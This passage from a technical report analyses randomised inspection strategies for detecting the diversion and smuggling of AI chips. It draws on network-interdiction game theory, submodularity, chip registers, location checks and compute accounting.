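Dahan and colleagues calculated n and m for 13 water networks and concluded that a utility can protect a large network well with a few carefully placed detectors. Nobody appears to have done the same calculation for AI hardware.

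### Why the number of attacks drops out

The bounds contain no term for the number of attacks. This is surprising at first, because a smuggler with six shipments seems harder to stop than a smuggler with one.

This is because the detection rate is the share of attacks detected, averaged over the draw. Suppose the attacker makes six attacks and spreads them at random over the m sites that share no inspection point, with at most one attack per site. Each of those sites is then attacked with probability 6/m. An inspection covers at most one of them, so b inspections detect at most 6b/m attacks on average, which is again a share of at most b/m. The defender can detect each attack with probability at least b/n, however many others there are.

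Dahan and colleagues proved the stronger result that the exact detection rate, not only its bounds, stays the same as the number of attacks changes. The defender can therefore choose a plan without knowing how many shipments to expect. But more attacks still mean more undetected ones: at a detection rate of 0.4, an average of 3.6 out of six shipments go undetected, compared with 0.6 for a single shipment.

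This result assumes that inspections are perfect, all attacks count equally, and the attacker can't see the draw. It also assumes fewer than n inspections, since n would cover everything, and fewer than m attacks. An appendix to *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* shows that both bounds still hold when there are exactly m attacks, but only the lower bound holds when there are more.

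A lopsided network shows why the upper bound fails. Suppose one distributor supplies ten data centres and another supplies one, so that n and m are both 2, and the defender has one inspection. An attacker with one or two shipments can hold the detection rate to one half by using the two distributors equally. An attacker who diverts servers from all 11 data centres at once can't split the diversions evenly, because ten of the data centres depend on the same distributor. The defender inspects that distributor and detects ten of the 11 diversions. Large-scale smuggling can therefore be easier to detect than the upper bound implies.

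If every inspection has the same sensitivity, both bounds can be multiplied by it. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the detection rate lies between 0.5 × b/n and 0.5 × b/m.

### When the two bounds do not meet

In some networks n and m are far enough apart that the bounds say little. Three data centres are enough to show this. Suppose three repair firms keep service logs, and that a firm's logs would reveal any servers missing from the data centres it services:

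| Repair firm | Data centres it services |
|---|---|
| Firm 1 | A and B |
| Firm 2 | B and C |
| Firm 3 | A and C |

The defender can audit one firm per round. Any two firms together cover all three data centres, and no single firm does, so n is 2. Any two data centres share a repair firm, so m is 1. The bounds place the detection rate between 1/2 and 1, a wide range for a defender deciding whether one audit is enough.

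A case this small can be solved exactly. Each data centre is covered by two of the three possible audits, so a defender who picks a firm at random has a 2/3 chance of detecting an attack, wherever it occurs. Each audit covers two of the three data centres, so an attacker who picks a data centre at random has a 2/3 chance of being detected, whichever firm the defender audits. Neither side can do better, so the guaranteed detection probability is 2/3.

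The defender gains by using all three firms even though two would cover everything. A plan that used only firms 1 and 2 would audit each half the time. Data centre B would be safe from theft because both firms service it, but A and C would each have only a one-half chance of detection, so the attacker would target one of them.

The bounds differ from the true answer because they use only whole numbers. If each of the three firms counts as half a point, the two firms that service each data centre still add up to one point, and all three firms total only 1.5. Dividing one inspection by 1.5 gives 2/3. For a single perfect inspection, this method always gives the exact guarantee, provided the fractions have the smallest total that still gives every data centre at least one point. For larger budgets it gives only an upper bound, because two inspections in the same round may cover the same site,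 which wastes effort.

### When some inspections work better than others

So far, every inspection of a given type has had the same sensitivity, but in practice one distributor might keep clean electronic records and another boxes of paper. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) gives each inspection point its own probability of detection and lets the points overlap. Bahamondes and Dahan suggest that the model would suit the study of criminal organisations that move illegal goods, as long as the number of paths is manageable, which they say is typical of illicit supply chains.

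In their model, an attack escapes detection only if every inspection covering it fails. If a diversion faces one inspection with a sensitivity of 0.5 and another with a sensitivity of 0.8, it escapes with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This calculation again assumes that the inspections succeed or fail independently.

In the simplest case, no two inspection points cover the same site, as with the five distributors. Bahamondes and Dahan note that a plan then only needs to specify how often the defender visits each point. For a single shipment, the defender should visit points with low sensitivity more often, so that no point is weaker than the others. The arithmetic is the same as for a cut, except that a distributor with a sensitivity of 0.5 counts as 1/0.5 = 2 places.

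Suppose inspections are perfect at three of the distributors and have a sensitivity of 0.5 at the other two. The five distributors then count as 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 places. With a budget of two inspections per round, the best guarantee from visiting distributors is 2/7, or about 0.29. The defender achieves this by visiting each distributor where sensitivity is 0.5 with probability 4/7 and each of the others with probability 2/7. Visiting all five equally often would guarantee only 0.2.

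With four inspections, the rule would give 4/7, or about 0.57, but the defender can't reach that because it would require visiting each weak distributor more than once per round. Inspecting both weak distributors every round guarantees 0.5, the most that distributor visits can achieve. The other three distributors need a visit only half the time to match that, which leaves half an inspection per round on average. Using some of that on the 16 data centres behind the weak distributors would raise the guarantee only to about 0.51, even if inspections there were perfect and independent of the distributor visits. At this stage, better records at the two weak distributors would help more than another inspector.

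Overlap makes the problem harder, because the defender also has to decide which points to inspect together. In the repair-firm example, suppose the defender audits two firms per round and each audit has a sensitivity of 0.5. Any pair of audits covers one data centre twice and the other two once, so the chance of detection is 0.75 at the first and 0.5 at the others. Choosing the pair at random gives every data centre a detection chance of about 0.58. Perfect audits of two firms would guarantee detection, so multiplying that guarantee by the sensitivity would give 0.5, which is too low.

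Bahamondes and Dahan tested their methods on ten natural gas networks, five in European countries and five in US states. Drones with infrared cameras could patrol within 50 kilometres of chosen stations, and the attacker could strike 2% of the pipelines. For eight of the networks, the defender had just enough drones to cover 80% of the pipelines from a fixed set of stations. For the other two, the coverage was 70% in Germany and 57% in France.

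In the exact results for Great Britain, with 13 drones and three attacks, an average of 1.68 attacks went undetected, so the defender detected 44%. In Texas, with 30 drones and 136 attacks, an average of 106.32 went undetected, so the defender detected 22%. The other eight networks fell between these two.

Covering 80% of a network thus doesn't guarantee detecting 80% of attacks. If the drones never moved, the attacker could put every attack in the part they didn't cover, and the guaranteed detection would be zero. Randomising their positions raises it to between 22% and 44%, still well below the 80% a minister might expect from the coverage figure.

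The test used real networks, but Bahamondes and Dahan drew the sensitivities at random between 0.5 and 1 and assumed that both sides knew them. They left the case where players are unsure how well inspections work, and have to learn from experience, for future work. Inspectors of AI hardware would start in that position, since nobody has published measurements of how often audits of chip distributors detect fake customers.

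## Can the best inspection plan be computed, and how do diminishing returns help?

When every route crosses a small cut and all inspections there work equally well, the r/k rule gives the best plan. Once inspections overlap or targets differ in value, no general formula exists, and a computer has to search through possible sets of inspections and possible routes. A large network has too many of either to list. The search also has to find the attacker's best response to a plan, because that response determines what the plan guarantees.

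### Finding the attacker's best route

If the attacker knows which sites the defender will inspect, the attacker's best route is easy to find. The attacker has to get past every inspection on the route, so if inspections succeed or fail independently, the chance of escape is the product of the chances at each site. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. If each inspected site has a length of −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the inspection's sensitivity, the shortest route has the highest chance of escape. Ordinary route-finding software can find it.

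Suppose one route has a single inspection with a sensitivity of 0.5, so the route's length is 0.69. Another has three inspections with a sensitivity of 0.2 each, for a total length of 0.67. The attacker should take the second route, where the chance of escape is 0.512 instead of 0.5. A perfect inspection has infinite length, so the software removes that site from the map.

Lin and colleagues proved that one such calculation also finds the best routes for an attacker with several targets. Its answers matched those of an exhaustive search on all 500 small networks they tested.

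The method fails when the defender randomises and the attacker can't see the outcome. Suppose a smuggler has to use distributor A or B, and then freight company C or D. The defender tosses a coin, inspects A and C on heads, and inspects B and D on tails. An inspection always catches a smuggler who uses that site. Each site has a one-half chance of inspection, but a smuggler who uses A and C escapes half the time, while one who uses A and D is always caught, because the defender inspects A on heads and D on tails.

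No set of lengths can describe this. The smuggler sometimes escapes through A and C and sometimes through B and D, so all four must have finite lengths. But the route through A and D would need an infinite length. This happens because one hidden draw decides all the inspections at once, so the checks along a route are correlated. Lin and colleagues use an example with this structure to show why the shortest-path method fails.

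They also proved that finding the best route against a hidden draw is NP-hard, meaning that a method that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has ruled out the opposite possibility, known as P = NP.

Jain and colleagues had proved the same thing in 2011 for perfect checkpoints, by turning a logic puzzle into a map. The solver of the puzzle has to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition in a list holds, where a condition is something like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each link on the map carries a label such as "x is true", and the attacker has to cross one link for each condition and one for each letter. The defender picks a label at random and blocks every link that carries it. The attacker gets through half the time on a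 route that never labels the same letter both true and false, and less often on any other route. Software that always found the best route would therefore also solve the puzzle.

The defender's problem is no easier. Lin and colleagues proved that finding the best fixed plan is NP-hard even with perfect sensors, and so is finding the best randomised plan. These results cover the worst cases, though, and many real networks are much easier to plan for.

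### Solving the game a piece at a time

The standard way to solve large games of this kind is the double-oracle method. An "oracle" here is a subroutine that finds one side's best response. Jain and colleagues used the method on their map of Mumbai as follows:

1. Start with a short list of inspection sets and a short list of routes, chosen arbitrarily.
2. Solve the small game in which each side can use only its own list. A standard linear program gives both sides' best randomised plans.
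3. Search all possible inspection sets for the defender's best response to the attacker's current plan, and add it to the defender's list.
4. Search all possible routes for the attacker's best response to the defender's current plan, and add it to the attacker's list.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither side can improve on what it already has.

In the game with a north and a south route, suppose the lists start with only "inspect north" and "go north". The attacker's best response is to go south, so the attacker adds "go south". The attacker now always goes south, so the defender adds "inspect south". With both options on both lists, each side's best strategy in the small game is to choose between them with a fair coin toss. Neither side can do better, so the method stops.

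At that point, each side's plan is a best response among all its options, including those on neither list, so the plans are an equilibrium of the full game. The method must eventually stop because the number of options is finite. In practice it often stops after listing a tiny fraction of them, but Wilder (2017) points out in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* that some games require listing every option, which makes the running time grow exponentially.

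The defender can also stop early with a known margin of error. The attacker's best response gives the value that the current plan guarantees, and the defender's best response to the attacker's plan gives the most that any plan could guarantee. In one test with 50 junctions, the gap between these two figures was within 1% of the highest target value after about 210 rounds, while finding the exact answer took 310 rounds.

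The searches in steps 3 and 4 are both NP-hard, and they take up most of the time. In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (2013), Jain, Conitzer and Tambe sped them up by trying a quick approximate search first and running the exact search only if the quick one found no improvement. They also began with inspections on the smallest cut around the most valuable target. The table compares the two versions on a map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions:

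| Checkpoints | 2011 method | 2013 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 34 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 4 | 9.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The 2013 version could also solve the game for the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds to place one checkpoint, about two hours to place five, and less than two minutes to place 15.

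Others have had less success with the 2013 method. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction* (2016), by Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues, reports that their own implementation often failed to finish overnight on a map of Mumbai with five checkpoints, and that small changes, such as moving the targets, greatly affect the running time. Wilder stopped the method after ten hours on random networks with only 250 junctions. A defender therefore can't tell from a map's size alone how long an exact solution will take.

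### A quick search proves nothing

Suppose an approximate search finds a route on which the attacker has a 30% chance of being detected. The plan then guarantees at most a 30% chance of detection, and possibly much less, because the search may have missed a route that is safer for the attacker. To certify the plan, the defender needs either the attacker's exact best response or a proven upper bound on the attacker's chance of escape along any route.

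Skipping this step can lead to plans that allow more damage. Tsai and colleagues' earlier planning method estimated the chance of detection by adding up how often the defender inspects each link on a route. Jain and colleagues tested the method's plans in 2011 by calculating the attacker's exact best response. On maps of southern Mumbai with 45 junctions, the plans were worse than the best one in 90% of trials, by an average of 215 units of damage when the average target was worth 500.

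Approximate methods have since improved. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published tests on networks of four to eight places, small enough to check the results against a full list of every option. They measured each difference as a percentage of the defender's range of possible payoffs.

The tests of fixed plans covered 3,500 cases: 500 networks, each with seven combinations of resource limits. The search begins with a sensor on every available link, downgrades or removes sensors until the plan fits the limits, and then tries upgrades and swaps. Its plans fell short of the best fixed plan by 3.64% on average and 48.36% in the worst case.

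The tests of randomised plans consisted of 500 comparisons in which both sides move at once and another 500 in which the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. When both sides move at once, the results differed from the full solution by 0.466% on average and 15.69% at most. When the attacker knows the probabilities, they differed by 0.433% on average and 4.34% at most. The 0.466% doesn't strictly measure how far the plans fell short, because a game can have several equilibria and the two calculations may have picked different ones.

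The best version of the search for the attacker's route also did well, matching an exhaustive search in 992 of 1,000 cases. But all eight misses were on networks with eight places, the largest that Lin and colleagues could check, and a chip supply chain would be far larger.

A failure to find improvements also doesn't show that a plan is the best one. On the four-place networks, the approximate searches found almost nothing to improve, yet the defender's payoff differed from that in the full solution by about 2% on average. Lin and colleagues state that their method gives no general certificate.

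### Diminishing returns when the attacker doesn't react

The defender's problem becomes much easier if each extra inspection adds less than the one before. The formal name for this property is submodularity. Let f(A) be the value of a set of inspections A, such as its probability of detection. The function f is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B, and every inspection s outside B,

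f(A ∪ {s}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {s}) − f(B).

The left side is what s adds to the smaller set, and the right side is what it adds to the larger one.

Suppose a smuggler uses six routes equally often and never changes habits. A customs broker's records would expose diversions on routes 1, 2, 4 and 5. One freight company's records cover routes 1, 2 and 3 in the same way, and another's cover routes 4, 5 and 6. Auditing the first freight company alone catches half of all shipments. If the defender is already auditing the broker, the same audit adds only route 3, or one shipment in six.

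A greedy method picks the most useful inspection, then repeatedly picks the one that adds the most to those already chosen, until the budget runs out. With two audits, it picks the broker and then either freight company, which together cover five of the six routes. Auditing both freight companies would cover all six, so the greedy plan achieves 83% of the best plan's detection.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy plan achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This holds if f is submodular, starts at zero, and never falls when the defender adds an inspection. With a budget of k, adding all k inspections from the best plan to the greedy plan would close the remaining gap in value between the two. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of that gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After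 k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. With four inspections, the guarantee is 68%.

*Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan, 2009) applies this to an attacker who doesn't respond to inspections. One of its examples is a gang of bank robbers who don't know where the roadblocks are and have no time to work out the best escape. In the model, the attacker moves through the network with fixed probabilities. An extra inspection on a route helps only if every other inspection on it has failed, and that becomes less likely as the defender adds more. Detection on each route is therefore submodular, and so is the average over all routes, even if inspections are imperfect. Finding the best plan is still NP-hard, but the greedy method finds one with at least 63% of the best plan's detection probability.

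The result is still useful inside the double-oracle method, even though a smuggler who never reacts is a poor model of an organised chip-smuggling network. In step 3, the defender looks for the best response to a fixed mix of routes, so the attacker doesn't react during that step. This is why the quick search in the 2013 method uses a greedy choice. On test networks with 50 junctions, the defender needed the exact search in fewer than 2% of rounds.

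Jain, Conitzer and Tambe also proved a loose upper limit on expected damage when the defender uses only greedy choices but the attacker's best responses remain exact. Expected damage is then at most 63% of the lowest achievable level plus 37% of the value of the most valuable target.

The theorem assumes that inspections have diminishing returns, but it does not show whether real inspections of chip plants and data centres do.

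### Why rerouting breaks the rule

When the attacker can see a fixed plan and choose another route, guaranteed detection is no longer submodular. In the two-route game, inspecting either route alone guarantees 0, and inspecting both guarantees 1. The south inspection adds 0 by itself but 1 after the north inspection, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

In the example network, four permanent inspections at distributors guarantee 0, and a fifth raises the guarantee to 1. None of the first four raises the guarantee, so a greedy method would have no basis for choosing them.

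Greedy choice can also go badly wrong when some options look slightly useful. Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* (2007), give an example that can be adapted to inspections. Suppose there are two ways to divert chips, and each has a specialist inspection that always detects it but never detects the other. There are also two general inspections, each with a 1% chance of detecting either kind of diversion. With a budget of two inspections, a greedy defender starts with a general one, because a single specialist inspection would leave the other kind of diversion undetected. The same reasoning leads the defender to choose the second general inspection. This plan guarantees about a 2% chance of detection, while the two specialist inspections would have guaranteed 100%.

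Krause and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method for choosing a fixed plan within the budget can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best result on every problem.

Tests by Lin and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. When they added sensors greedily, starting from none, the resulting plans fell short of the best fixed plan by an average of 42.85%, compared with 3.64% for the method that starts with sensors everywhere. Rerouting probably explains at least part of the difference, since a single sensor often only sends the attacker elsewhere.

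### Spending more on a fixed plan

Krause and colleagues get around the problem by allowing the defender a larger budget. Their method first picks a target detection level, say 50%. It then scores each set of inspections by its average detection over all routes, counting any route above 50% as 50%. This capped average is submodular, and it reaches 50% only when every route does. The method adds inspections greedily until the average reaches 50%. If this takes more inspections than the larger budget allows, the method tries a lower level. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.

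The result is at least as good as the best fixed plan with k inspections, but it may use up to αk inspections, where

α = 1 + ln(M).

When inspections are perfect, M is the largest number of routes that pass through any one inspection site. When they are imperfect, the method must first convert detection scores to whole numbers, and M is the largest total score for one inspection over all routes. Krause and colleagues also proved that no fast method is likely to have a noticeably smaller α in general.

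If distributors' records reveal resale in the example network, inspecting a distributor covers eight routes, so α is 1 + ln(8), or about 3.1. The best fixed plan with five inspections checks all five distributors and catches everything. The theorem guarantees an equally good plan with at most 15 inspections, but the method would find the five distributors immediately, because each covers eight routes and a data centre covers only one.

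A larger budget improves a fixed plan's guarantee only if the plan then covers every route. With four inspections, the best fixed plan in the example network guarantees 0, so a promise to match it is worthless. The method also needs a list of all the routes, which rules it out for large road maps. Jain and colleagues counted at least a trillion routes on their map of southern Mumbai, and a single inspection site shared by all of them would make α about 29.

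### Randomising within the budget

Randomisation can raise the guarantee without a larger budget, as the coin toss did in the two-route game. It also makes the calculation easier, because the defender can build a good randomised plan from a series of greedy choices.

*Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (2011), by Krause, Roper and Golovin, presents a method that gives near-optimal randomised plans whenever detection is submodular for each fixed choice by the attacker. As Wilder describes it, the defender makes a greedy choice in each round against the current weights on the attacker's options, and the weights then shift towards options the defender has neglected. In the two-route game, inspecting north puts more weight on the south route, so the defender inspects south next, and the choices go back and forth. The final plan picks one of these rounds at random, which in this game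 is close to a fair coin toss.

Wilder's comparison implies that such a plan achieves about 63% of the best guarantee any randomised plan could give. The method must store a separate weight for every route, so it is practical only when there are few enough routes to list.

Wilder's own method avoids the list. It first assumes, as a simplification, that the defender decides independently whether to inspect each site, each with some probability. Without correlation between inspections, the attacker's best response is again a shortest path. The method repeatedly finds that path and raises the inspection probabilities where that would help most, until the budget is used up.

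Independent draws can exceed the budget, though. If the defender inspected each of five distributors with probability 0.8, it would make four inspections on average, but about a third of draws would select all five. Wilder therefore uses swap rounding to convert the probabilities into a coordinated draw that never exceeds the budget. This conversion never lowers the average detection on any route.

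The resulting plan has at least (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the best possible value, minus an error that the defender can make as small as desired by running the method for longer. The defender can also make the method's probability of failure as small as desired. One factor of 1 − 1/e comes from the search, and the other comes from treating the sites as independent. For example, suppose a route passes ten sites and the defender has one perfect inspection. Choosing one of the ten at random always catches the attacker. Inspecting each site independently with probability 1/10 catches the attacker only 65% of the time, because some draws select several sites and others select none.

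In the example network, the best guarantee from four perfect inspections at distributors is 0.8, so the theorem ensures only about 0.32. The result should usually be much closer to 0.8. On random road-like networks small enough for the exact method to finish, Wilder's plans were within 6% of the optimum, and Wilder's method also handled networks with 1,000 junctions.

Wilder scores a plan by the value of the attacks it stops, not by the damage from those that succeed. When targets differ in value, a plan with 40% of the best possible score may still allow far more damage than the minimum.

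Wilder's approach also gives the defender a proven upper bound on the chance of escape by any route, and therefore on damage, without solving the NP-hard problem. The shortest path gives the attacker's exact chance of escape under independent draws, and the coordinated draw can only lower it.

### Is a supply chain small enough to solve exactly?

The inspection game is much easier to solve for a supply chain with few layers than for a city's roads. A driver crossing Mumbai makes dozens of turns, and each turn multiplies the number of possible routes. A chip's route from plant to distributor to data centre involves only two choices. The example network has 40 routes, and it would have only 200 if every data centre could buy from all five distributors.

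A map with 100 distributors and 5,000 data centres has at most 500,000 such routes. A computer can check every route by adding up the probabilities of the draws that would catch the attacker there. This gives the attacker's exact best response to a hidden draw. Finding that response is NP-hard on general networks because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but this growth can't happen if the number of steps is small and fixed.

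The defender still has far too many sets of inspections to list, since there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 sites out of 1,000. The double-oracle method doesn't need to list them, and if it computes the attacker's best responses exactly, it can give a certified plan even if it has to stop before finding the best one. Computing the best plan is therefore probably practical for a short supply chain, although nobody appears to have tried it on real data.

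Resale between shell companies could change this. Suppose there are 100 such companies, and any of them can sell to any other. There are about 94 million ways to pass a server through four of them in turn, which a computer can still check. For chains of six, there are about 860 billion. A defender who expected chains that long would need a method that doesn't list every route, such as Wilder's.

Another option is to simplify the map. Iwashita and colleagues allow inspections only on links that belong to a few well-chosen cuts. They then merge places that no longer need to be distinguished and treat identical parallel links as one wider link. On 400 random road networks, the method left fewer than 200 routes in each. On the map of Mumbai, it took 10 to 30 seconds with the same numbers of checkpoints and targets that Jain, Conitzer and Tambe used.

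The simplified plan may not be the best one. In tests on three kinds of random network, it was optimal in more than 99% of the cases that Iwashita and colleagues could check, and in the worst case expected damage was 13% above the minimum. But the ceiling on damage from the simplified map also holds on the full map, because simplifying removes some places to inspect without giving the attacker new routes. The tests used roads and random networks, but this guarantee applies to other networks too. A defender with a complicated supply chain could inspect only at distributors and data centres, solve that smaller game exactly, and have a valid ceiling for the whole chain, provided that the map includes every route.

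## Do inspections of a real chip supply chain have diminishing returns?

Inspections have diminishing returns if each one can expose a violation by itself. Many proposals for AI hardware instead compare two records, such as a list of chips shipped and a count of chips on site. The second inspection can then be worth more than the first, so a defender who plans greedily may choose neither.

### Inspections that work alone

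Suppose smugglers have diverted servers along a particular route. Whether an inspection would reveal the diversion doesn't depend on what else the defender inspects. The defender may not know in advance which inspections would reveal it, since that can depend on which servers an inspector happens to open.

Let f(A) be the probability that at least one inspection in the set A would reveal the diversion. Adding another inspection s helps only when s would reveal it and nothing in A would:

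f(A ∪ {s}) − f(A) = P(s reveals it and no inspection in A does).

Let B be a larger set that contains all of A. If every inspection in B would miss the diversion, so would every inspection in A. The chance that s reveals the diversion when nothing in B does is therefore no higher than the chance that s reveals it when nothing in A does, where each is the probability of both events happening together. So s adds no more to B than to A, which is the definition of submodularity. An average of submodular functions is also submodular, so the result holds for any fixed mix of routes.

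The proof doesn't require inspections to succeed or fail independently. The proof by Gutfraind and colleagues does, because it multiplies the chances of escaping each inspection on a route. Correlation changes how much the defender detects but leaves diminishing returns intact. Suppose two inspections each have a sensitivity of 0.5:

| How the errors are related | Chance that at least one works | Added by the second |
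|---|---|---|
| The same forgery fools both or neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One works exactly when the other fails | 1 | 0.5 |

The second inspection never adds more than the 0.5 it would have added alone.

The Super Micro case looks like the top row. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants used the same dummy servers for both inspections. A second visit adds little if it relies on the same labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and then checking a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. A sticker can't pass the cryptographic check, so that check should catch some of what the first one misses.

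### Records that have to match

An inspector who counts 980 servers in a data centre has learned little without knowing that 1,000 arrived. The production ledger, which lists the 1,000, doesn't show where they are now. Suppose the two together would detect a diversion half the time:

| Inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Production ledger only | 0 |
| Site count only | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 |

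The count adds nothing by itself but adds 0.5 once the defender has the ledger, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The proof above doesn't apply because whether the count reveals anything now depends on what else the defender has inspected.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives an abstract example in which the second observation is worth more than the first. Two fair coins are tossed, and an observer wants to know whether they landed differently. Seeing one coin leaves the probability at one half, but seeing both gives the answer. In a supply chain, the first coin could represent whether the ledger places a server at a site, and the second whether the server is there, so that a mismatch is a violation. The paper also proves that information has diminishing returns when the observations are independent given the hidden facts, as when several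 inspectors check whether the same server is missing and make independent errors.

A greedy method can overlook matching records entirely, since each scores zero at the start. A shortcut that Gutfraind and colleagues use makes this worse. If an inspection's gain can only shrink as the plan grows, the computer can skip recalculating any inspection whose earlier gain is already too low for it to be chosen. On 50 artificial networks, this cut the average number of calculations from about 31,885 to 30. But a site count that scored zero before the ledger was added to the plan would stay at the bottom of the list, even if the ledger had made it useful.

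Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they know which chips belong there. Inspectors of AI hardware often lack a record of this. BIS has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but these show cumulative shipments, not current stock. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centres in one special approval programme must keep them and report twice a year. Even without exact records, a visit can expose a very large diversion, for example if the building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

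Sampling makes it harder to match sales records with installed chips. Scher and colleagues propose comparing declared data centres with chip sales, and suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples of the sales data. If inspectors check 10% of sales records and 10% of installed chips, choosing each sample separately, they can compare the two for only about 1% of chips. Checking the record and the chip for the same 10% would let them compare all of that 10%, with the same amount of work.

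### What a register changes

A chip register gives every later inspection a record to compare with what the inspector finds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that when a chip goes missing, its latest registered holder should be responsible. An auditor can then pick a chip from the register and ask its holder to produce it. If the holder can't, the auditor has shown a violation without needing any other inspection.

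Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check chips without visiting. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the holders perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Suppose a company has diverted 20 of its 1,000 chips and can't retrieve or fake them. Then 50 requests have about a 65% chance of including at least one missing chip, and 100 requests have about an 88% chance. The second 50 requests add much less than the first 50, so returns diminish once the register exists, but without the register BIS wouldn't know which chips to ask for.

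The register itself can be false. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that a plant could under-report production, or that an owner could falsely report having melted chips down. In both cases the register would match the site count, so comparing them would not reveal the missing chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests monitoring production lines to get a reliable total, since fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023.

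Location checks can work alone, but a register makes them more useful. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds normally means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A fast reply to a server near a forbidden location is evidence that the chip is there, even without a register, but a chip that never replies is suspicious only if the defender knows it should be running somewhere.

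As a hypothetical example, if location checks alone detected 20% of diversions, a register alone detected none, and the two together detected 60%, the register would add nothing by itself but 40 percentage points once location checks were in place. Neither would help much while chips are in transit because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, a chip can't respond to a location check until someone installs it and connects it to a network.

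### Shortfalls within the margin of error

Some chips leave a data centre for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 export-controlled chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. If the register didn't record replacements, they could account for a shortfall of 40 chips.

Suppose a company has three warehouses, each missing 40 chips, and BIS treats a total shortfall of up to 100 as a possible record-keeping error. BIS already has the ledger, so counting one warehouse reveals a shortfall of 40 and counting two reveals 80, both within the margin. Counting all three reveals 120, which exceeds it. The chance of detection is therefore 0 after one or two counts and 1 after the third.

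A customer who rents from several cloud providers creates the same problem. If a rule capped each customer's total at 760 H100s, someone renting 300 from each of three providers would break it, but audits of any two would find only 600. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. One query to a shared system could then replace three audits.

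Returns from inspections can increase even without a sharp cut-off. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), on choosing which measurements to pay for, considers the sum of two independent signals and some noise, all with equal variance. This sum could represent a total shortfall spread over two warehouses. Learning the first signal gives about 0.29 bits of information about the total, and then learning the second gives another 0.5 bits.

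Compute accounting has both difficulties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier estimating how much computing a data centre did and checking whether its declared work explains nearly all of it. Neither total is useful without the other. The margin of error is also wide, because a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%.

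One method converts declared work into chip-hours by assuming a utilisation rate. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% but the operator secretly achieves 50%. The declared work then takes only 80 of every 100 chip-hours the verifier allows, leaving 20 for hidden work. If the verifier assumes 50% to prevent this, an honest operator who achieves 40% can't account for a fifth of its chip-hours. In this example, the verifier can't tell whether a discrepancy below 20% comes from hidden work or low utilisation.

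Combining accounts from several data centres helps if the verifier's errors are independent, because they partly cancel. With a 20% margin at each of four equally large data centres, the margin on the total would fall to about 10%, and a hidden 15% would stand out. If the error is the same at every data centre, the margin stays at 20%, and an operator can hide 15% at each one however many accounts the verifier combines.

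Baker and colleagues suggest making thresholds less sharp by penalising ambiguous findings partially, or with some probability, so that cheats can't split a large violation into small ambiguous ones. In the warehouse example, BIS could impose a penalty with a probability of 1% for each missing chip, up to 100%. Counting one, two or three warehouses would then lead to a penalty with a probability of 40%, 80% or 100%. The third count adds only 20 percentage points, so returns diminish again. But an honest company with ten clerical errors would face a 10% chance of a penalty.

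### A measured case

In experiments on a single Nvidia H200 chip, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a sensor on the chip's power supply could reveal secret training. The chip's declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. A program learned what this work looks like from one set of recordings, and a second set determined its alarm threshold. Together, these recordings are the reference for judging the live signal, which reveals little without them.

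With a complete reference, the monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the main test, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson then removed parts of the reference:

| Work the program learned from | Work used to set the alarm level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | Generating text, idle | All 188 episodes caught, one false alarm |
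| Generating text | Generating text | Training flagged, but also in alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generating text | Generating text, idle | None of the 188 episodes caught, no false alarms |

The verifier has one more recording in the third row than in the second, but it no longer detects anything. The program has never learned what an idle chip looks like, so it gives idle time a high score, which raises the alarm level above the scores for training. Unless the program also learns from the missing recordings, the extra evidence reduces detection, which can't happen in the union-of-events model.

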